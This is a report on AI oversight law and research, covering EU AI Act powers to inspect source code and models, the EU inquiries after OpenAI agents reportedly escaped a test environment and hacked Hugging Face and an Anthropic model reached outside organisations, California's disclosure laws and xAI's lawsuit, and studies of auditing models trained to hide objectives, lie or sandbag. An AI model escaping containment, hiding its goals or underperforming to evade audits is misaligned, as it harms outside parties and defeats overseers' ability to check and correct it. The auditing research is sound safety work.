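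The provider's best argument against giving the authority the source code is that the paired tests already prove the fault, so the authority could find a breach and order the provider to fix the tool without seeing the code. The authority could answer that it has to know whether the documentation is accurate, and that it cannot judge a correction without knowing what caused the fault. This answer is stronger if the provider denies that the tool uses career breaks at all.

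The provider also could not easily use privacy law to excuse its missing tests. To check for bias, a company may need sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity, and the Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended this permission to companies that use these systems, so an employer can run its own checks.

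Many hiring tools will run on a general-purpose model from another company, and the tool's provider may not have the information that the authority wants. Under the original text of Article 75, an authority that has made all appropriate efforts to get this information can ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. Lawmakers have since amended other parts of this procedure.

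### What inspectors may do with a secret

*Article 78*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, binds the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the Act. They must protect trade secrets, expressly including source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it. In the hiring case, the authority could not publish the code or give it to a rival vendor.

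The authority could still use the code as evidence for its decision, and it could warn employers that the tool marks down people who have taken parental leave. Article 78 does not restrict such warnings, exchanges with other authorities or duties under criminal law. The Commission and national governments can also share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality agreement. EU trade-secret law still protects people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

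Article 74 gives the rejected applicant no right to see what the authority sees. Under Article 86, she can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision and the main reasons for it, which is close to what CK won from her credit bureau. If she later sues, the duty to delete may hurt her case, because the authority might already have deleted the data that would support it. A careful authority would keep at least a record of its tests and reasons.

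### The shorter path for general-purpose models

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The rules are stricter for the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists nuclear and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these "systemic" risks.

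The European Commission normally starts by asking for documents. Under *Article 91* of the Act, it can request the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before making this formal request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, in effect a round of questions.

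The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself after consulting the board of national representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation if the information from the first stage is insufficient to judge compliance. It also allows one to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, an advisory group of independent experts. In either case, the Commission can ask for access to the model, including its source code.

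| | High-risk system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | National authority | AI Office, which can appoint outside experts |
| Condition for seeing the code | Access is necessary, and tests and audits are exhausted or insufficient | Company's information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Components the rules name | Datasets and source code | Source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and the model's internal state |

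The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has applied since August, lets the Commission request as much access as the company's own employees have, or more, if this suits the purpose of the evaluation. The company may not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation. Outside experts must be independent, and the Commission looks at any contracts they had with AI companies during at least the previous 12 months.

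Under the same regulation, the Commission can require a company to switch off any logging that would track its inspectors. This prevents the company from learning which tests they ran and training the model to pass them. It also removes a record that either side could use in a later dispute over what the inspectors did, so the Commission would need to keep its own reliable log.

Once the Commission has opened a case that could lead to a fine, it can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy in a document, supply a redacted copy and briefly describe every redaction, according to the regulation's text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). If the company fails to do so, the Commission may assume the document contains no secrets. It can also disclose a real secret if there is an overriding interest, after giving the owner a week to object.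 Hattingh's complaint about disclosure laws that in effect presume redactions are valid does not apply here.

A company accused of a breach can see the evidence against it, even when the file contains another company's secrets. Its outside lawyers and technical experts normally get the unredacted documents but may not show them to their client. This is closer to the protective order in the New Jersey case than to the procedure in CK's case, where the judgment did not guarantee that anyone on her side would see the secret.

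Companies that refuse an evaluation can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". According to the same article, Anthropic agreed to share its Mythos model only in June 2026, after months of requests from the EU. The Commission could not yet compel companies to give access.

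The Commission can also stop a company from putting a model on the market, even before it opens formal proceedings, if it has preliminary evidence of a breach and the danger is urgent. It had no comparable power under the Digital Services Act to block the release of Grok's image feature.

### The report that accompanies a model

Companies can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission (2025) describes the code's Safety and Security chapter as state-of-the-art practices for managing systemic risks. Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, xAI has signed only this chapter, and Meta has not signed. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act and show that they do in some other way.

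The chapter's main document is the Model Report. Besides the reasons for going ahead, the company has to include:

- a description of the model, how the company built it, and how it is supposed to behave;
- the risks the company identified, its test results, and the safeguards with their limitations;
- any reports from external evaluators and security reviewers;
- an account of how the model changes the wider risks, for example by making new kinds of attack possible.

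The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version with its main reasons at release, so the public could be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office has the full report. The Commission therefore does not review safeguards before every release, and the company alone decides whether they are sufficient.

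The company must update the report when something undermines its conclusions, such as a serious incident or a new way around the safeguards. It normally updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. A fixed schedule does not guarantee a careful update. Snap revised the early versions of its My AI assessment without noticing the "high" rating it later called a mistake.

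The company should normally also have independent evaluators test the model. It can skip this step if the model is as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In either case, it has to give its reasons in the report. The second exception is practical because few organisations can run these tests, but a company could also benefit from it by offering evaluators unattractive terms.

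The company publishes only a summary of the full report, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission an early occasion to use its powers. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Articles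 91 and 92 suggest this order, with dialogue before formal requests and an evaluation of the models as a possible next step.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the Commission's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. It is unclear when OpenAI and Anthropic received theirs. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August, while Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, places the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. There may have been more than one round.

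On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc notes that a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not publicly found that either company broke the law.

### Does the research exemption cover the tests?

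Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market or into service. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that, because of this exclusion, lawyers doubted the Commission's power to investigate. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an account of the Euronews report, he also thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as having gone into service because it escaped, and says that lawmakers never envisaged such escapes.

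An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and the Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why someone should be responsible for the damage, but it does not show that the AI Act makes them responsible, since a company can be liable for a break-in under other laws.

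The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. Agents that were supposed to stay in an isolated environment fit this definition poorly, so this exception does little to answer Scannell's objection.

People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg another argument: the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument has more support in the Act. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, says companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty begins before release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside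 the Act. Scannell could answer that a duty to notify is not a duty to contain a model securely, and that the exemption would mean little if risk assessment rules applied to every experiment.

The companies' obligations depend largely on whether they later released the models. gdpr.blog.hu (2024) quotes the Act's preamble, which excludes models used solely for research before release but preserves every obligation once a company puts the model on the market. If OpenAI or Anthropic released one of the models involved, it would have had to account for the escape in its risk assessment, and the Commission could ask for the test records behind that assessment. If the model stayed in the laboratory, Scannell's reading seems stronger, and the Commission would have to persuade a court that an accidental escape can count as putting the model into service.

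## California's disclosure laws and xAI's trade-secret challenge

In the EU, a regulator receives the full risk report on an advanced model, and the public gets a summary at most. California relies more on publication. Since 1 January 2026, the state's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to publish safety documents, although they may remove trade secrets first. A second law, AB 2013, requires makers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data and has no exception for trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop AB 2013 in December 2025. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and xAI's appeal was still undecided at the end of November.

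### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a biological attack planned with the model's expert help or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

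The law creates four kinds of record, which Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists:

| Record | Contents | When | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | How the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | Updated every year, with changes published within 30 days | Everyone |
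| Transparency report | The model's uses and restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the part outside evaluators played | By the time a new or substantially modified model is released | Everyone |
| Summary of risks from internal use (large developers) | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
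| Incident report | The date and nature of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services |

According to the law firm ZwillGen, a developer can meet the second duty with the system card it would probably have published anyway. The framework describes what the company plans to do about every model, and the transparency report describes what it did about one model, so a reader can check the report against the framework. If the company promises in its framework to test whether its models help with biological weapons, and the report includes no such test, readers can ask the company why.

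California does not approve models before release, and SB 53 does not require outside testing. A company that used no external evaluator can comply by disclosing that it used none. *California SB 53* (2025) states that safety will depend on developers taking care in proportion to the risks they can foresee, as well as on transparency.

The confidential records are exempt from California's Public Records Act, which normally lets people request government files. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may still share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

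### The rule on redactions

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 on these terms:

1. The redaction must be necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law.
2. The published version must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.
3. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

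The developer applies this test itself. It does not have to send the full text to anyone, and the law has no procedure for a researcher, journalist or customer to challenge a redaction. Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general could in principle sue over a redaction that was not "necessary", and the five-year rule means the evidence should still exist. But the attorney general would first have to suspect a problem from a document with the relevant passage missing.

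SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements may be more useful. LexBlog says the ban covers large developers' claims about catastrophic risk and about whether they follow their own frameworks. A company that published its good test results and redacted the bad ones could arguably violate the ban even if everything it published were true.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought the two closer, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Hattingh noted that the New York bill, as it stood in September 2025, allowed the attorney general and the state's homeland security division to request a developer's unredacted safety protocol. Of the four bills he examined, only California's lacked such a right.

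### Two proposed repairs

Hattingh objects to unchecked redactions based on trade-secret claims that are only arguably valid. He also sees a problem with valid claims, because the public may need to know a genuine trade secret to understand a danger. Requiring justifications for redactions does little about either problem, because none of the bills specified what justification would be sufficient.

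His first repair is a public-interest exception to trade secrecy, for information the public needs about catastrophic risks and how developers manage them. Take an invented transparency report on a test in which specialists tried 200 times to get a model to help them make a nerve agent:

| Passage | Reason for redacting it | Under SB 53 | With Hattingh's exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording that got past the safeguards | Public safety | May stay secret | May stay secret |
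| The safeguards failed in 14 of 200 attempts | Trade secret | Developer decides, and the claim is doubtful | Must be public |
| How software generated the 200 attempts | Trade secret | May stay secret | Public as far as readers need it to judge the test |
| The price the developer paid for the software | Trade secret | May stay secret | May stay secret |

The third row would cause the most arguments. Readers need to know roughly how the developer produced the 200 attempts to tell whether they were a serious test, and a competitor might need to know little more than that to copy the method.

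The second fix is a procedure for reviewing such arguments. The developer would submit its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who would judge them against the legal standard. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redaction or propose another way of telling the public what it needs to know. The developer would then publish the revised document. Legislators could make this review mandatory or optional, or assign it to an independent body. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge secrecy claims and let members of the public petition it to do so. Several states have similar procedures for the chemicals used in fracking.

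The Illinois and Michigan bills instead called for an annual audit by a reputable outside firm. Hattingh doubts that this would settle disputed claims, because the developer would choose the auditor, who would have many other things to check.

There are good arguments for leaving the decision with developers. If an official wrongly orders publication, an appeal cannot restore the secret's value, whereas a wrongful redaction can be corrected later. Companies may also invest less in a dataset or a method if rivals will get it for free. And because companies are free to write their own frameworks, one that expects to lose its secrets can describe its tests more vaguely or run fewer of them. Hattingh cites this freedom as a reason his exception would not burden developers too much, but developers could also use it to get around the exception.

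These arguments are much stronger for training data and model design than for safety results. A competitor gains little from learning that a safeguard failed 14 times in 200, and if it copies a good safety test, its users benefit. The confidential review would also partly address the first argument, because the company could propose alternative wording before anything became public. The review would still need staff who understand the tests. METR's 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report relied partly on examples missing from the public version, so redacted passages can matter to an expert's judgement.

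### When disclosure counts as taking property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be protected property and that the government can take it by publishing it.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides in order to get permission to sell them. Congress changed the law in 1978 so that the agency could publish data on health and safety. The Court asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy when it submitted each set of data, and the answer varied with the date:

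| Data submitted | The law at the time | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | An explicit promise to keep trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Clear notice that the agency could publish | No |

The agency could publish the newest data because Monsanto had known the terms when it applied for permission to sell. Even for data from the middle period, the Court left Monsanto to seek compensation rather than forbidding publication. A company that can sue the government for compensation would therefore struggle to persuade a judge to block a disclosure law on this ground.

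In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston went further in protecting secrets. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them if doing so could reduce public health risks. The court struck down the law. Although nobody had promised the companies secrecy, the court found that they had a reasonable expectation of it because American law had traditionally let them keep their recipes secret. The lead opinion also rejected the argument that the companies had received the right to keep selling cigarettes in the state in exchange for disclosure.

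Hattingh worries about this second route. If states spend ten years letting AI companies redact whatever they call a trade secret, the companies could cite that practice as a tradition, and a court might strike down a stricter law. He therefore considers the public-interest exception more urgent than the review procedure. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, treats the same redactions as a "safety valve", because a company that may remove its secrets has little basis for claiming that the state has taken them. The exemption protects SB 53 from a takings claim now but could make its successor easier to attack. California could easily have added a sentence to SB 53 warning developers that the exemption may be narrowed later.

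### xAI's case against AB 2013

AB 2013 has no such safety valve. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 for generative AI released to Californians since January 2022, free or paid. Companies of every size must post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop the system. It has to address at least 12 topics, including:

- where the datasets came from or who owns them, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
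- what kinds of data they contain and roughly how much;
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information;
- when the developer collected the data and first used it;
- how and why the developer cleaned or altered it;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data produced by a computer.

AB 2013 exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

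xAI, which now goes by the name SpaceXAI, filed its complaint on 29 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The next day it posted a short summary of its own data, which it said revealed no secrets. On 16 January it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law against the company until the end of the case. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026) quotes its description of the secrets as "fiercely protected". xAI made three constitutional claims: California was taking its property, forcing it to speak, and enforcing a law too vague to follow.

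Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026, but he accepted that xAI was entitled to sue. The company had published as little as it could, and the state would not rule out taking action against it. PPC Land (2026) describes how he dealt with each claim.

**Taking.** Bernal agreed that datasets could in theory be trade secrets. But xAI had written about AI companies in general and had not stated that its own datasets were unusual or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. It also acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about a "generalized, abstract" approach. A company in this position must describe its secret precisely enough to win without giving it away. Courts can usually make this possible with sealed filings and protective orders like the one in the New Jersey DNA case.

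**Speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How strict the limit is depends on the test a court applies:

| Test | What California would have to show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a rule closely fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Bernal applied it |
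| Relaxed review | Broadly, that the required information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is not excessive | California and its supporters |

Bernal reasoned that a rule forcing a company to address the public directly would normally face strict scrutiny, but that this one probably regulated commercial speech, because it informs people who are choosing between AI products. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes parts of his order showing that he found the relaxed test appealing. He hesitated to apply it because the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside cases about misleading advertisements. To show how disclosure could be useful, he gave the example of a buyer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. He found it hard to believe that no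 consumer could learn anything from a training-data summary, but thought that evidence at trial might still show the benefit to be small or the law too broad. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, which was not enough for an injunction.

xAI argued that AB 2013 is vague because it does not define "dataset". Bernal pointed out that xAI had used the word without difficulty in its own complaint. He held that a list of topics is not vague just because it is incomplete. He left the harder questions, such as how the law treats systems licensed from another developer, until a company actually faced them.

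The judge found only that xAI had not done enough to have AB 2013 suspended at this stage. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that he did not rule that the law is constitutional.

### Would the summaries give anything away?

The summaries already online create difficulties for both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic complied without suing. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's page as a list of broad sources, such as public material, partners, users and synthetic data, with collection starting around 2018. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts pages like this, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to reveal anything valuable.

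But California justifies the law as a help to consumers, and a page that general is not much help to them either. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok learned from one of her drawings. The summary may give her a source and a range of dates to investigate, but AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Requiring more detail would strengthen both California's consumer argument and xAI's trade-secret argument.

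The strength of xAI's property claim also depends on when it developed each model. xAI developed some versions of Grok before September 2024, when no California law required it to publish a summary, and Sokhansanj thinks that applying the law retroactively could help the company. But these versions are more like Monsanto's earliest data than its data from the middle period, because California had never promised xAI secrecy, and the Supreme Court found no taking of the earliest data. The Boston court's reasoning about tradition would help xAI more, but it does not bind courts in California. For models developed after the law passed, xAI's claim is much weaker because the company had notice of the duty.

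### The appeal

xAI took the refusal to the Ninth Circuit. In its opening brief, summarised in MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argued that the state had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which Bernal himself thought generally insufficient. In its view, he had refused the injunction because California might find a better reason later. Its reply in September added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

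According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California responded that facts that help people choose a product are "classic commercial speech". The state also argued that xAI had still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

Outside groups filed briefs in July. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argued for the relaxed test on the ground that accurate information about products serves the purposes of the First Amendment (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). A group of AI researchers warned that undisclosed training data can hide "benchmark contamination", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). This occurs when test questions or their answers appear in the training data. The model's score then partly reflects memory, and a risk assessment based on it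 may be wrong in either direction. A high-level summary of the training data would seldom reveal a particular leaked test, but it could help a reviewer decide where to start looking.

The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair because AB 2013's 12 topics are a minimum and almost any fact about a product might interest some buyer. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Proceedings before Bernal are on hold in the meantime, but developers still have to publish their summaries.

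### How a ruling could affect risk assessments

The appeal concerns only the injunction. If California wins, xAI can return to Bernal with evidence about its particular datasets. If xAI wins because AB 2013 is vague or takes its property, the ruling would probably do limited damage to SB 53, because that law lets developers remove trade secrets.

A broad ruling on free-speech grounds would matter far more. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if the judges applied strict scrutiny to disclosure laws of this kind, companies could use the decision against SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for a group supporting California, expects the state to win, but he points out that repeated requests for injunctions could lead courts to suspend and revive such laws unpredictably while models become more capable.

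SB 53's published framework and transparency reports would be the most vulnerable to challenge. The confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services might survive, because Bernal distinguished a duty to address the public from a duty to report to the government. If only the summaries survived, California's arrangement would be closer to the EU's.

Even if California wins the case over AB 2013, SB 53 might still be open to challenge. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. Most of what AB 2013 requires resembles the disclosures the court allowed, because it consists of facts in a developer's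 own files. SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk are more like reports on financial risk, since both contain judgements about harm that has not happened. A court could uphold AB 2013 because its disclosures are factual and still doubt that a state may compel a company to publish its opinion of how dangerous its product is.

The judges in xAI's case will not decide when a company may redact a risk assessment, because AB 2013 has no redaction rule for them to interpret. A win for xAI also would not affect the Model Reports it has agreed to send to the EU's AI Office.

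## Experiments on how much access auditors need

A published risk summary, even one without redactions, contains only what its writers noticed and chose to include. Independent testers see only how a system responds to the questions they think to ask. To find out what more access adds, researchers have given auditors different levels of access to models whose faults the researchers already knew. How much access auditors needed depended on what they were looking for. Outputs alone were enough to measure unequal treatment of two groups, but auditors had to see inside a model to catch falsified answers.

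### Three audits with increasing access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied how far an auditor could see into a model, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. The auditor was a probe, a small neural network that they trained to do the audit. They used the probe's number of parameters, or adjustable values, to represent computing power.

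A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. At the lowest access level, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added the scores behind the output, such as the probability of each word. Higher levels added the activations of the hidden layers one layer at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination of access, data and computing power 64 times.

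| | Unequal treatment | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor wants to know | Whether the model favours one of two groups on average, and by how much | Whether the answer the developer hands over really belongs to the query | Whether the model is lying |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
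| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

For unequal treatment, auditors succeeded if they estimated the gap between the groups with little error. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs. An authority investigating a hiring tool could measure discrimination with pairs of CVs, and would need the source code mostly to find the cause.

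For the other two tasks, the researchers used AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie or falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In the falsification task, the developer replaced the model's answer with its answer to a similar input that the model classified the opposite way. A probe given only the answer stayed at 0.5, however many queries it had. On average, access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and so retains the most information about what the developer actually fed in. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.69.

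Most of the lie detector's gain from access came from a single hidden layer, the one nearest the output. With 3,000 transcripts, the detector averaged 0.90 with no hidden layers and 0.98 with one. With one layer and only 100 transcripts, it still reached 0.92. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so on this task a company could have kept most of the model closed without weakening the audit much. However, the results varied by model. Using only the text of the replies, the detector scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

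### When more access did not help

Goyal and colleagues trained the probe on cases in which the model was instructed to deceive, then tested it on other kinds of lies, such as denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions. With full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On lies in which the model is pressured into picking a different answer from the one it normally gives, the score fell to about 0.5 for both models that the researchers report in detail. On these lies, the probe did slightly better with word probabilities alone than with word probabilities and hidden layers together. When the probe had access to hidden layers, more transcripts also tended to lower its score.

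The likely reason is that the probe had learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, and more detail helped it do so more precisely. This could be dangerous in a real audit, because an auditor might test a lie detector on familiar lies, get an excellent score, and then clear a model that lies for other reasons.

The exact figures will not carry over to other audits. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each, and the researchers trained the probes on more than 1,000 similar models for which they knew the right answer, a collection auditors seldom have. A better method might also achieve more with the same access. The study gave no access beyond activations, so it does not measure the value of weights, training data, internal documents or logs.

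### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran what they called an auditing game. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. This task was more open than lie detection, which looks for one known problem.

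*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the model's objective. The team that failed could only send queries to the model, and Goyal and colleagues note that access to the weights and training data led to success. This supports giving auditors deep access, but one failed team is weak evidence, because its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. The result also does not separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. Someone who can search the training data may come across the material that taught the model its objective without interpreting the weights.

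Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, have since had an AI agent play the same game, with tools for chatting with the model, analysing data and examining the model's internals. The agent solved the game 13% of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early theory. When the researchers pooled the findings of many agents run in parallel, the rate rose to 42%. Better access therefore did not make up for a narrow search. Anthropic later rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta, and released it with its training data so others could test their methods on it.

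### Tests with many models and many tools

Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models. Some models flattered every user, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The researchers also trained every model not to confess. An AI investigator could chat with each model, usually with one extra tool, and then had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

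| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that starts the target's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the target to continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

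The three best tools all worked from outside the model. Tools that examined the model's internals helped with some of the easier models, but they lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on the models most strongly trained not to confess. The honesty tool made results worse because models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time investigating them. In another case, where the model faked solutions to coding problems, a tool correctly pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general coding questions.

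These results depend partly on the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a fairly small model. A more capable model might make better use of the same evidence. The outside tools also require more access than a public chat window provides, since many companies do not let users write the start of a model's reply or bypass the chat format. A developer could give auditors these functions without showing them any weights.

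Auditors did much worse against a team that was trying to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which auditors tried to identify models that hide their abilities during tests. Developers may underestimate how dangerous such a model is and release it with too few safeguards. One team prepared five models, two of which performed badly unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors could question the models and examine their activations. After up to 160 hours of work between them, they had classified one model correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

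The auditors then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They caught the model they had missed earlier, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full abilities of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved a harmless model too, which made it hard to tell harmless models from underperforming ones.

This is still useful to a regulator that mainly wants to know what a model can do. The regulator can ask for such training before testing the model, without having to establish whether the model was hiding anything. The UK's AI Security Institute, which led the work, cautions that outside testers cannot always train the models they test, and that the method may not suit open-ended tasks where a perfect answer is hard to write.

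### Are planted faults realistic?

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find because researchers tend to create them with brief training on one subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary web text to models from before and after such training and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference often revealed the subject of the training, even though the text was unrelated to it. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking produced cooking terms.

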